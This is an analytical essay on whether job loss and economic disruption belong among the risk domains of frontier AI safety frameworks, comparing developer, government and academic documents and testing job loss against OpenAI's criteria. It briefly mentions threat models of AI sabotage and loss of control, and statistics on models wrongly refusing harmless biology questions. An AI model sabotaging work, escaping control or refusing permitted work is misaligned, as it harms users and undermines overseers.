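# Objections to treating economic disruption as an AI safety assessment domain

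## What would it mean to add economic disruption to AI safety assessment?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for a short list of severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before releasing them. Each danger on the list is called a risk domain. A developer's frontier safety framework is its published set of rules for this testing and for the protections the results require. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write them, and by December 2025 twelve developers had published theirs, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common domains are biological weapons, cyberattack and the automation of AI research itself. METR's table of what the twelve frameworks cover does not include job loss.

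Some researchers and lawmakers think AI safety work should also cover the economy. Here, labor displacement means workers losing jobs, hours or pay because AI does their tasks. Economic disruption includes both displacement and its effects on wages, inequality, consumer demand and public revenue. For example, a translator is displaced if her agency halves her hours because AI does some of her work. If the same happens to enough translators, bookkeepers and junior programmers, it becomes economic disruption, because shops lose customers and the government loses income tax.

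### How a framework works: one biological example

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a fairly typical procedure, which the company used when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

An assessment starts with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability would lead to a harm. OpenAI reserves its framework for "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In the biological case, the company imagines a novice with a basic technical background who wants to make a known pathogen. Laboratory work goes wrong in ways that experienced people recognize but written instructions rarely cover. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, treats this hands-on knowledge as one of the main bottlenecks. A model that could coach the novice through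 each failed step would remove that bottleneck.

The next part is the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires added protections. OpenAI has two, called "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, beyond what they could have done with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole production process with no human involved. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and while still developing one that reaches Critical.

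OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to find out whether Astra had reached High. Each has an indicative threshold, which OpenAI based on human experts' scores. For the virology test, those scores came from SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the questions. Astra refuses many questions in this area, and a refusal could hide knowledge, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct.

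| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra scored above the line on three of the four tests, although on the multiple-choice test it did so only when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI suspects that two of the tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish strong models from one another, and says that laboratory studies might yet change the conclusion. It rated the model High as a precaution. Even in one of the field's most developed domains, then, the finding is a judgment based on proxies. A fair assessment of whether job loss is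 measurable enough for a framework would compare it with this domain rather than with an imagined exact science.

A High rating requires OpenAI to supply safeguards, which are measures a developer takes to lower the risk. The company trained Astra to refuse dangerous biological requests, and on its test of the most severe ones the model responded safely 99.8% of the time, up from 94.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless biology questions that the model did not wrongly refuse fell slightly, from 98.9% to 97.8%. OpenAI also uses a monitoring system in which a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and a second model reads them and blocks dangerous answers. Vetted life-science organizations can get looser limits.

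The release decision comes last. Staff compile one report on capabilities and another on safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews both and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Outside specialists tested Astra before release and supplied evidence, but the company made the decision. Its leadership judged the safeguards sufficient and released Astra on September 3.

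It matters which dangers are on the list because a finding under these rules can lead a company to slow its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company had temporarily slowed its work, partly because of early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattack and partly because of a separate security incident. The slowdown included a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release.

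The list can also change. OpenAI has five criteria for adding a danger to it, which a later section discusses. In 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework, partly because many of the challenges persuasion poses call for solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Opponents of adding job loss make much the same argument about unemployment.

### Reporting, tracking and gating

"Adding a domain" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often mean different ones. Suppose a developer can measure what share of a bookkeeper's work its newest model completes to a professional standard.

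Reporting is the weakest form. The developer publishes that figure, but this triggers no automatic action. Governments, unions and employers can decide how to use it.

Under tracking, the developer picks a threshold in advance, perhaps the point at which a small firm could keep its accounts without a bookkeeper. It tests each new model against that threshold and prepares for one to cross it. For example, it might warn a labor ministry some months ahead or pay for workers to retrain.

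Gating is the strongest form. A model over the threshold stays unreleased until someone judges the safeguards sufficient, just as Astra would have stayed unreleased if OpenAI's leadership had found the biological safeguards inadequate. It is hard to say what a safeguard against bookkeepers losing work would look like, and much of the case against gating depends on that question.

OpenAI calls biology a "Tracked Category", but the category is a form of gating in the sense used here, because the company cannot release a model rated High without safeguards. Its "Research Categories" are closer to reporting. These are dangers that OpenAI studies but does not yet hold to the full procedure, and it promises to share summaries of its findings on them where feasible.

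A bill in the US Senate already mixes these forms. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. Its opening section lists "healthy labor and other markets" among the things at risk from advanced AI. The bill would require developers to take part in a testing program run by the Department of Energy. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), no developer could put an advanced model on the market until the model met the bill's safety criteria. This is close to gating, with a government department taking the place of the company's own advisory group.

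However, the bill does address labor markets in a milder way. FedScoop reported that the program would collect data on "adverse AI incidents", including a significant erosion of healthy labor markets, loss of control over a system, and threats to critical infrastructure. Collecting data on damage to labor markets is a kind of reporting, which is different from holding a model back because of that damage. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Blumenthal described a federal body "scrutinizing these AI models for threats to infrastructure, labor markets, and civil liberties", which would fit any of the three forms.

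### The academic proposal

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) makes the research case for including economic disruption. The paper, which argues for a view instead of presenting an experiment, won an Outstanding Position Paper award at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Hazra and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers concentrate on harmful content, manipulation and existential risk, and think too little about how AI will affect work over the medium and long term. They suggest that the greatest immediate risk may be the disruption of people's agency and economic dignity as workers.

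One of their reasons comes from the economics of saving. In the standard theory, people plan their spending over a lifetime, borrowing when their income is low, saving when it is high, and living on the savings in retirement. To do this, they need to roughly predict their earnings. Hazra and colleagues argue that when AI makes careers unstable, workers save more as a precaution and tie their spending to their current pay. If they are right, some of the harm falls on people who still have their jobs but fear losing them, which is one way displacement can lead to wider disruption.

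They also expect the gains to be uneven, because AI increases the supply of skills that used to be scarce and so lowers what those skills can earn, while the owners of AI companies live on capital and lose nothing. Citing work by Kulveit and colleagues, they worry that replacing people's labor could also weaken their control over their society, since people influence it partly by taking part in its work. The rest of the paper's six risks concern poor countries that depend on foreign AI, students who learn less because they rely on chatbots, and developers who train models on copyrighted books and art without fair payment.

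The paper's evidence for displacement is thinner than its theory. Its main figures come from a 2024 study of online freelance markets by Demirci and colleagues. The study found that job posts for writing and coding fell 21% relative to posts for manual work after the release of ChatGPT, and that posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators arrived. These figures are decent evidence that demand fell for particular kinds of freelance work, but they provide little evidence about how many people lost income or about employment in general.

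Hazra and colleagues make six recommendations:

1. Governments should expand unemployment insurance, establish comprehensive safety nets and offer retraining. AI researchers should be aware of job displacement and "address safeguards" when they develop automated systems.
2. Researchers should work on open AI, with open data and model weights, so that a few large firms do not control the direction of the technology.
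3. Readers should be able to find out whether a text is the work of a person, an AI or both, and universities and conferences should keep up with detection tools.
4. Policymakers should require AI companies to watermark what their models produce, and the companies should use better safety benchmarks to measure how well their protections work.
5. Policymakers should make companies disclose their training data, and should build auditing tools and royalty schemes for the people whose work is in it.
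6. Workers, and not only AI companies, should lobby on AI policy, so that large firms do not capture the regulators.

Only the first deals directly with job loss, and nearly all of it is a program for governments. It contains no test that a developer could run on a model and no threshold for a model to cross. Its single line about safeguards does not describe any. Benchmarks come up under watermarking. Elsewhere in the paper, Hazra and colleagues complain that researchers race through benchmarks that ignore the future of work, but they do not sketch one that would account for it. They also consider slowing AI progress and find some logic in it, but they prefer other measures because development might move elsewhere. It would be hard to count them as supporters of gating.

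The proposal that critics object to combines the paper's claim that the future of work belongs within AI safety with the system of thresholds and release decisions that developers built for weapons and cyberattacks. A reader could accept the whole paper and still think that a frontier safety framework is the wrong place to address unemployment.

The paper discusses three opposing views. The first is that markets will adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, and that rigid rules would slow the growth that creates new jobs. The second is that AI safety should deal only with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of mass death or comparable harm. The third favors technical work on human control over labor-market policy, which could be premature or quickly out of date. Hazra and colleagues reply directly only to the second view. They borrow the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction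 between decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a rogue AI, and accumulative ones, in which the slow erosion of economic and social structures ends in collapse. They place declining prosperity and impaired learning in the accumulative group. They add that people are poor judges of remote catastrophes, so those should not be the only concern. They present the market argument fairly but don't answer it, which is a gap because most economists would raise that argument first.

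### The four objections

There are four main objections to adding the domain. The first is that job loss is a question of how to share the gains and losses from a useful technology, which legislatures should settle through taxes, insurance and retraining. The second is that customers pay for the same capability that displaces workers, so a developer could reduce the harm only by making the product much less useful. The third is that safety teams have limited staff and attention, and a domain as broad as the economy would draw both away from testing for catastrophes. The fourth is the risk of political capture, in which an interest group, a company or the government of the day steers the assessment toward its own aims.

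How much each objection matters depends on how economic disruption is included in safety assessment. The objection about what customers pay for could defeat a proposal to make releases depend on the results, but it hardly affects a published statistic. Dilution depends on how much work the assessment takes, and a developer that already collects usage data can report on it with far less work than it would need to build and maintain a new set of threshold tests. The temptation to capture the assessment grows with the consequences of the result, which are greatest when a bad score can block a release. Even if policy is left to legislatures, a legislature designing unemployment insurance would presumably find the published figures useful.

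## Which frameworks leave economic disruption out, and what do they do with it instead?

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all leave job loss off the list of dangers in their frontier safety frameworks. Some governments and expert bodies count it among the risks of AI, but they ask mostly for monitoring and public policy.

The developers have five main documents. OpenAI has its *Preparedness Framework* and, since May 2026, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy new laws. Google DeepMind has its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Anthropic has its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, which contains its own rules, and *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), which contains its proposals for legislation.

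Jobs appear more often in documents from outside the companies. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, names them in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). An international group of experts and companies covers them in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). They also come up in the International AI Safety Report, an expert panel's review of the evidence, and in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill.

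| Document | Risks it lists | What it does about jobs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Sets no threshold |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Sets no threshold |
| EU Code of Practice | The same four | Does not name them among the four |
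| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Sets no threshold |
| Anthropic, Advanced AI Framework | Biological risk, cyber risk, loss of control, automated research | Leaves them to a separate Economic Policy Framework |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | Mainly biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control | Sets no threshold |
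| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Reviews the evidence |
| China's framework, version 2.0 | Inherent, application and derivative risks | Warns of disruption to employment; guidance only |
| World Internet Conference | Five areas, from crime to catastrophe | Recommends long-term monitoring |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control, threats to infrastructure, erosion of labor markets and others | Reporting: collects data on the damage |

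### What the developers' lists contain

OpenAI lists risks in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own rules for the most serious dangers, and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The four categories in the *Frontier Governance Framework* match the four risks that the Code requires its signatories to assess.

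One of the four is harmful manipulation, which covers influence operations and election interference. It is close to persuasion, the category that OpenAI dropped from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025. OpenAI has since brought the category back, but it has yet to define capability tiers for manipulation, whereas it defines three for cyberattack. It calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to do more good than testing before release. OpenAI doesn't explain why it brought the category back, but the European Code is the obvious candidate. If so, a regulator can put a danger on a developer's list even when the developer thinks model tests are the wrong way to address it. Job loss could be added in the same way, and it would probably start as something close to reporting.

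The law is likely to have more influence over time on which risks these frameworks cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, describes how new legislation increasingly builds these documents into its reporting requirements. Legislators can then take up what belongs on lists that companies first drew up voluntarily.

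Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds, two of which concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower of these if it significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and the higher if it can replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to design new weapons. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could plausibly commit sabotage and raise the odds of a later catastrophe.

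The remaining threshold, automated research, is the most closely related to jobs. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also count if automation plausibly explained much of the increase.

The staffing half of that definition tests whether AI can do the work of a whole group of employees. Anthropic uses it because faster AI research could bring all the other dangers sooner, not because of what would happen to the researchers. Similarly, a model reaches the middle of OpenAI's tiers for loss of control partly by having about the same impact as a human expert on long, complex tasks, such as building a software product from start to finish. Both companies therefore already define some thresholds by how well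 a model can replace skilled workers, but they use the results to draw conclusions about security and control, not employment.

Listing a risk in its policy also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Before version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, because the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while others continue. Under the new version, it publishes Risk Reports, which explain why it thinks a model's benefits do or do not justify the risks. If Anthropic added job loss to this policy, the most likely result would be another chapter in a Risk Report, rather than the automatic stop on releases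 that some critics picture.

The evidence on Google DeepMind is less direct. METR's December 2025 comparison included it among the twelve companies and showed no domain for job loss. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an unsigned blog post from September, describes the thresholds at all three companies as mainly about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The post would be a weak source on its own, but it is consistent with METR's comparison.

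Recent initiatives in Washington also leave out economic disruption. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, published by GCSP, a security-policy center in Geneva, the scheme centers on cybersecurity and rules out mandatory licensing.

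On September 29, six technology companies signed a joint commitment at the White House on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Wang and Wu (2026), in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, a column for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, complain that the commitment deals mainly with cyber and biological risks and omits employment and income distribution. They want AI governance to cover both technical safety and worker protection. The remedies they discuss for workers include unemployment insurance, retraining and perhaps a social-insurance levy on companies that replace many workers with AI. These are labor and tax policies, much like those Hazra and colleagues recommend.

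### Anthropic's two frameworks

Among the developers, Anthropic has been the most explicit about where it thinks AI's effects on jobs belong. In June 2026 it published two proposals for governments, along with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The Advanced AI Framework covers catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, while the Economic Policy Framework covers preparing workers and the economy for AI and sharing the financial gains. Anthropic calls them "two sides of the same challenge".

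The Advanced AI Framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Each developer would test its models for the four risks in the table and publish a summary of the results. It would also publish regular reports on its overall level of risk, hire at least one independent evaluator to review its work in public, and protect its models from theft.

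The government would then have legal authority to block or deter the release of any model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, which is gating in the terms used here. Fines would depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter version and adapt it as models improve and the supply of qualified evaluators grows.

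The economic half of Amodei's proposal, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* describes it, includes wage insurance, tax incentives, capital accounts for citizens and a larger safety net. Amodei also calls for better data on job losses from AI and raises universal basic income as a possibility. These measures would affect workers, employers and the tax system. They would not let a government stop a model because it could do most of a bookkeeper's work, although the other half of the proposal could be used to stop one that helped people build a virus.

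Axios quotes Amodei as saying it is reasonable to expect larger and possibly more lasting disruptions to the labor market than earlier technologies caused. So the absence of jobs from the four tested risks doesn't reflect a belief that the economic harm will be small.

Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement why jobs are absent from those four. The reason is unlikely to be that unemployment needs a response from society while a weapons risk needs a change to the model, because half of Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework is about making society more resilient to the dangers it lists. For biology, Anthropic recommends screening orders for synthetic genes, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment. For cyberattacks, it recommends replacing old software in critical infrastructure. It evidently thinks that a danger can call for both a test of the model and a public program.

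A better guess is that Anthropic keeps the list of risks short because any listed risk could lead to a blocked release. It wants a government to have the power to block releases only for catastrophic harm, and it warns against regulation that is too broad or heavy-handed. That would be a good reason not to block releases over their effects on jobs, but a much weaker reason not to publish figures about those effects.

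The split also affects what US states could regulate. Anthropic would let a strong federal law override state laws only on the safety functions it covers, and would leave states free to regulate everything else. It gives child safety and consumer protection as examples. Employment would presumably be another, so a state could still write its own rules on AI and jobs.

OpenAI has also kept its economic proposals out of both of its safety frameworks. It published them separately in April 2026, in the paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*.

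### The official documents that include jobs

The International AI Safety Report 2026 groups risks by source and effect into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and covers the labor market under the last. The panel's task was to assess evidence for policymakers. The report supports the claim that labor displacement belongs in a discussion of AI safety, but it doesn't set up reporting, tracking or gating by developers.

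China has gone further than the panel by naming employment in an official safety framework. Commentators agree that the framework covered jobs by 2025 but disagree about when this began. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* finds job displacement among the indirect effects in the first version, from 2024. China Daily treats the whole category of derivative risks as new in version 2.0, from September 2025, and reports that this version warns that AI misuse could disrupt labor and employment structures. Sheehan and Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, count labor-market impacts and weapons misuse among the risks that show how far version 2.0 moved from the original.

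Version 3.0 keeps the division into inherent, application and derivative risks. Inherent risks come from flaws in the model or its data, such as a tendency to invent facts. Application risks come from use, for example when an AI agent misuses its permissions. Derivative risks include effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, as well as the possibility that AI might escape human control. The Chinese committee, TC260, therefore puts social effects and loss of control in one category, while OpenAI and Anthropic treat loss of control as a core danger and leave social effects out.

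This framework includes economic disruption but isn't binding, so a Chinese developer doesn't have to hold back a model because bookkeepers may lose work. It still has some practical force. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng explained that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies, and that companies can earn users' trust by following it.

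The Chinese government also handles employment through separate policy. In August 2025 the State Council called for more training in AI skills and stronger assessment of employment risks. In January 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported that the labor ministry would release a document on AI and jobs, with support for key industries, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*. China's approach resembles Anthropic's more closely than it appears to in the table, because China names the danger in a safety document but gives much of the remedy to a labor ministry.

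The most useful scheme for deciding between these forms comes from World Internet Conference experts led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. It ranks situations by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene. Consequences depend on how far the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

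World Internet Conference contributors base their recommendations on the ranking. If a danger is urgent and its effects could be widespread and hard to reverse, they recommend tests before release, with capability thresholds set in advance. If the effects could be widespread but build up slowly, they recommend long-term monitoring across occupations and groups of people, with the findings used to adjust training and support for people changing jobs. Employment falls under "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", where they judge current harm to be limited and expect the effects to accumulate. Their recommendation for jobs is therefore a form of reporting, though governments and researchers would do much of the measuring.

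They illustrate the slow build-up with a study by the Bank of Korea. Between June 2022 and June 2026, the number of employed South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. In the same industries, employment among people in their fifties rose. The pattern is consistent with companies using AI for junior work, but the bank could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring. A developer trying to judge one model by figures like these would find it much harder to isolate that model's effect.

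Under the scheme, a risk can also move from monitoring to pre-release testing if it speeds up or becomes harder to reverse, so the experts advise regular reviews. On this view, the case against testing models for job loss depends on how quickly the losses come.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill falls between these approaches. It calls only for reporting on labor markets, but it makes that reporting part of a program that could keep a model off the market. No other document that includes jobs does this.

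### Stated reasons and inferred ones

Few of these omissions come with an explanation. The clearest explanation is in *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a classification of AI risks written mainly at Ashoka University in India. *ASTRA* excludes labor-market disruption because it counts something as an AI safety risk only if a new version of the AI could conceivably mitigate it.

Aggarwal and colleagues ask whether a developer could fix a harm through technical changes. A lending model that discriminates by caste passes this test because its developer could retrain it on better data, and a model that makes malicious deepfakes passes because its developer could add guardrails. The deliberate use of an autonomous weapon in war fails because the weapon is working as designed. They put labor-market disruption in a separate group with digital addiction and the decline of people's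 thinking skills. They call these risks ill-defined and systemic, and argue that technical changes alone cannot solve them. They still rank them among AI's "most existential threats".

The rule has some basis, because the usual way of fixing a model can make displacement worse. If a new version of an accounting model makes fewer mistakes, for example, a small firm has more reason to let its bookkeeper go.

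But Aggarwal and colleagues apply two different standards. They include a risk if a new version could conceivably mitigate it, yet they exclude labor disruption because technical changes alone could not solve it, which is a much harder test. Deepfakes would fail that test as well, since guardrails on one model don't affect people who switch to another. Labor disruption would pass the easier test, since a developer could conceivably release a version that does less bookkeeping. Excluding it requires a further premise, that making a model worse at useful work doesn't count as fixing the problem. That premise may well be right, but it is the objection about what customers pay for, and Aggarwal and colleagues don't argue for it. Their paper also has a narrower purpose than a frontier safety framework. It proposes a database that starts with education and lending in India and doesn't govern the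 release of any model.

Anthropic gives a more general reason. In the introduction to its policy, it says it wants to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and that its usage rules and societal impacts research deal with other concerns. It doesn't single out jobs there. It also uses "catastrophic" loosely, for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", so someone could argue that sudden mass unemployment would qualify. Anthropic's wording shows that it chose a narrow list, but not that it considered including unemployment and decided against it.

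OpenAI explained why it removed persuasion, and critics of a jobs domain often extend that explanation to unemployment, but the extension is their own inference. The more cynical suggestion, that developers leave job loss out because they sell products that automate work, is also an inference. The motive is plausible, since a company has an obvious interest in not rating its main product as a hazard. But the lists would look the same if developers had started from weapons and cyberattacks and never seriously considered employment.

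## Does job loss meet the criteria that admit other risks?

OpenAI has published the test it uses to decide which dangers belong in its *Preparedness Framework*, so anyone can apply the same test to job loss. OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. Plausible: "It must be possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables.
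2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
3. Severe: a plausible threat model ends in severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. Net new: nobody could produce the outcome with the tools of about 2021, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
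5. Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm at once, or nobody can prevent it because there are no "feasible measures to remediate" it.

A risk that fails one of OpenAI's criteria can still become a Research Category if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons risks to this group in 2025, partly because it can't fully study them without access to classified information. So failing a criterion doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI considers a risk minor.

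The criteria may change. In August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It cited concerns about cyberattack, monitoring and control of its models, not jobs.

### Pathway and measurement

Plausibility is the easiest criterion for job loss to meet. It requires a pathway that someone can identify, even if that pathway is unlikely. For example, a model could become good enough to close a small firm's monthly accounts, the firm could cut its bookkeeper's hours, and other firms could do the same. A skeptic can reply that the harm might not follow, because cheaper accounting could lead firms to buy more of it or bookkeepers could find other work, but these possibilities only make the pathway less likely.

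OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement, because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities "could have hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The pathway from automated bookkeeping to bookkeepers losing work is at least as specific.

Measurability is more contested. The argument for including job loss is that OpenAI only has to measure a capability, and it already defines one threshold by the amount of skilled labor a model can supply. A model reaches the High threshold in self-improvement if its effect, compared with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI could define a threshold for accounting in the same way.

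The argument that job loss fails the criteria rests on the words "closely track". A model might be able to do most of a bookkeeper's tasks for years before firms trust it with them, and some firms may never reorganize their work around it. It seems OpenAI could measure the capability, but a high score might not predict job loss. A later section examines how much employers' choices weaken the link between the two.

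### How many lost jobs would count as severe?

"Hundreds of billions of dollars" naturally means at least $200 billion. Comparing job loss with that figure requires knowing how much a displaced worker loses.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used US Social Security earnings records for 1974 to 2008 to estimate how much men lost in earnings after mass layoffs. Men who lost their jobs lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. Both figures are present values, which add up the losses over the twenty years after the layoff and discount them by 5% a year, so later losses count for less.

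Suppose each worker had earned $60,000 a year. The number of workers needed to reach a given amount of damage is that amount divided by the loss per worker:

| Unemployment at the time | Loss in years of pay | Loss per worker | Workers needed for $200 billion | Workers needed for $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 1.4 | $84,000 | 2.4 million | 6.0 million |
| Above 8% | 2.8 | $168,000 | 1.2 million | 3.0 million |

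Job losses in past recessions were large enough to pass OpenAI's bar for severity, so AI could pass it without causing anything unprecedented. From 2007 to 2009, American employers laid off 6.9 million people who had held their jobs for at least three years. Using a much narrower definition, Davis and von Wachter count about 2.7 million displacements of men aged 50 or younger between 1980 and 1985. Even at the lower estimate of $84,000 each, their losses total about $227 billion.

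However, these figures are gross losses, so they leave out what customers, employers and other workers gain when a task becomes cheaper (discussed in the next section). OpenAI doesn't specify whether it means gross or net damage, and someone who counts only net damage could accept every figure in the table and still deny that job loss is severe.

The estimates also cover only men aged 50 or younger who had at least three years in the job and worked for firms with at least 50 employees that then cut their workforce by 30% or more within two years. Davis and von Wachter chose these workers because such layoffs often do serious damage. They note that many job losses, perhaps most, cost people little, and that the US had roughly 9 million layoffs a quarter at 2011 employment levels. Multiplying $84,000 by the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI would therefore exaggerate the harm, probably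 by a lot. But the estimates also leave out young people whom firms never hire.

The loss per worker doubles when unemployment is high, so total losses can grow faster than the number of people who lose their jobs. If a million workers lose their jobs when unemployment is low, the loss is $84 billion, but if three million lose them when it is high, the loss is $504 billion, six times as much. This assumes that displacement by AI would work like a recession, which is uncertain. In a recession, demand for most kinds of work falls and later recovers. If AI takes over bookkeeping, other industries might keep hiring, which would reduce the losses, but demand for bookkeepers might never recover, which would increase them.

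### Deaths after displacement

Deaths can also meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and there is decent evidence that losing a long-held job kills some people. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) linked Pennsylvania wage records to federal death records to follow men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. It counted a man as displaced if he left that employer between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's employment in the following year was at least 30% below its peak.

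In the year after they lost their jobs, these men had death rates 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, their death rates were still 10% to 15% higher. If that later increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 1.0 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

Sullivan and von Wachter tested whether illness explains both the job loss and the deaths, since firms may lay off their least healthy workers first. They compared whole firms, including the workers who stayed, and the results were consistent with their main finding. They attribute the early deaths to acute stress. For the later ones, they estimate that lower average earnings could account for 50% to 75% of the effect.

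A rough calculation relates this to OpenAI's threshold. If two in every thousand of these workers would ordinarily die in a given year, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would be 2,400 deaths among 1.2 million workers. An increase of 50% to 100% would add 1,200 to 2,400 deaths in the first year and a few hundred a year after that. So extra deaths would reach the thousands at roughly the number of workers who would together lose $200 billion in a bad labor market.

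I would not lean too hard on that result.

The recession in Pennsylvania was severe, and Sullivan and von Wachter think their estimates may overstate the typical effect. They found little effect on men who lost their jobs near retirement age. European studies are mixed: one found extra deaths among Swedish men for up to four years after their workplaces closed, while another found no such effect in Finland. Death rates across a whole population tend to fall during recessions, perhaps because most workers keep their long-term earnings and gain some free time. The Pennsylvania figures therefore apply to people who lose stable, well-paid jobs, not to everyone in a weak economy.

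### Is the harm net new?

The case against is that job loss is not a new harm. Factories closed and firms laid people off long before 2021, and the recessions above, in which frontier AI played no part, did damage on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. A bookkeeper who loses her job to a model is in much the same position as one who lost hers to a spreadsheet or her employer's bankruptcy.

But OpenAI applies this criterion more loosely than its name suggests. Its High threshold in biology concerns novices becoming able to make known pathogens, which experts could already make. For cyberattacks, part of the concern at High is that a model would automate and multiply existing kinds of attack. An old harm can therefore count as net new if AI lets more people cause it, or makes it much larger or much cheaper to cause.

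Job loss could qualify on the same basis. In 2021, a firm with five employees couldn't buy software that did most of a bookkeeper's work, including the judgment calls, for a small fraction of the salary. If firms could buy such software for dozens of occupations at once, the scale and low cost of automation would both be new.

Whether job loss meets this criterion depends on how someone describes the outcome. Two million people losing their jobs would not meet it, because that has happened before, but two million professionals losing their jobs within a year to software that costs a few dollars a day might. The biological example depends less on wording, because an attack by a novice who could not otherwise have made the pathogen is an additional attack, whereas an AI layoff may only replace one that would have happened anyway. Job loss probably meets the criterion if displacement is much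 broader or faster than in earlier waves of automation, and fails it otherwise.

### Is it immediate or beyond remedy?

This is the hardest criterion for job loss to meet. A worker feels the loss of a paycheck at once, but the criterion concerns severe harm, here meaning hundreds of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, and harm on that scale builds up gradually.

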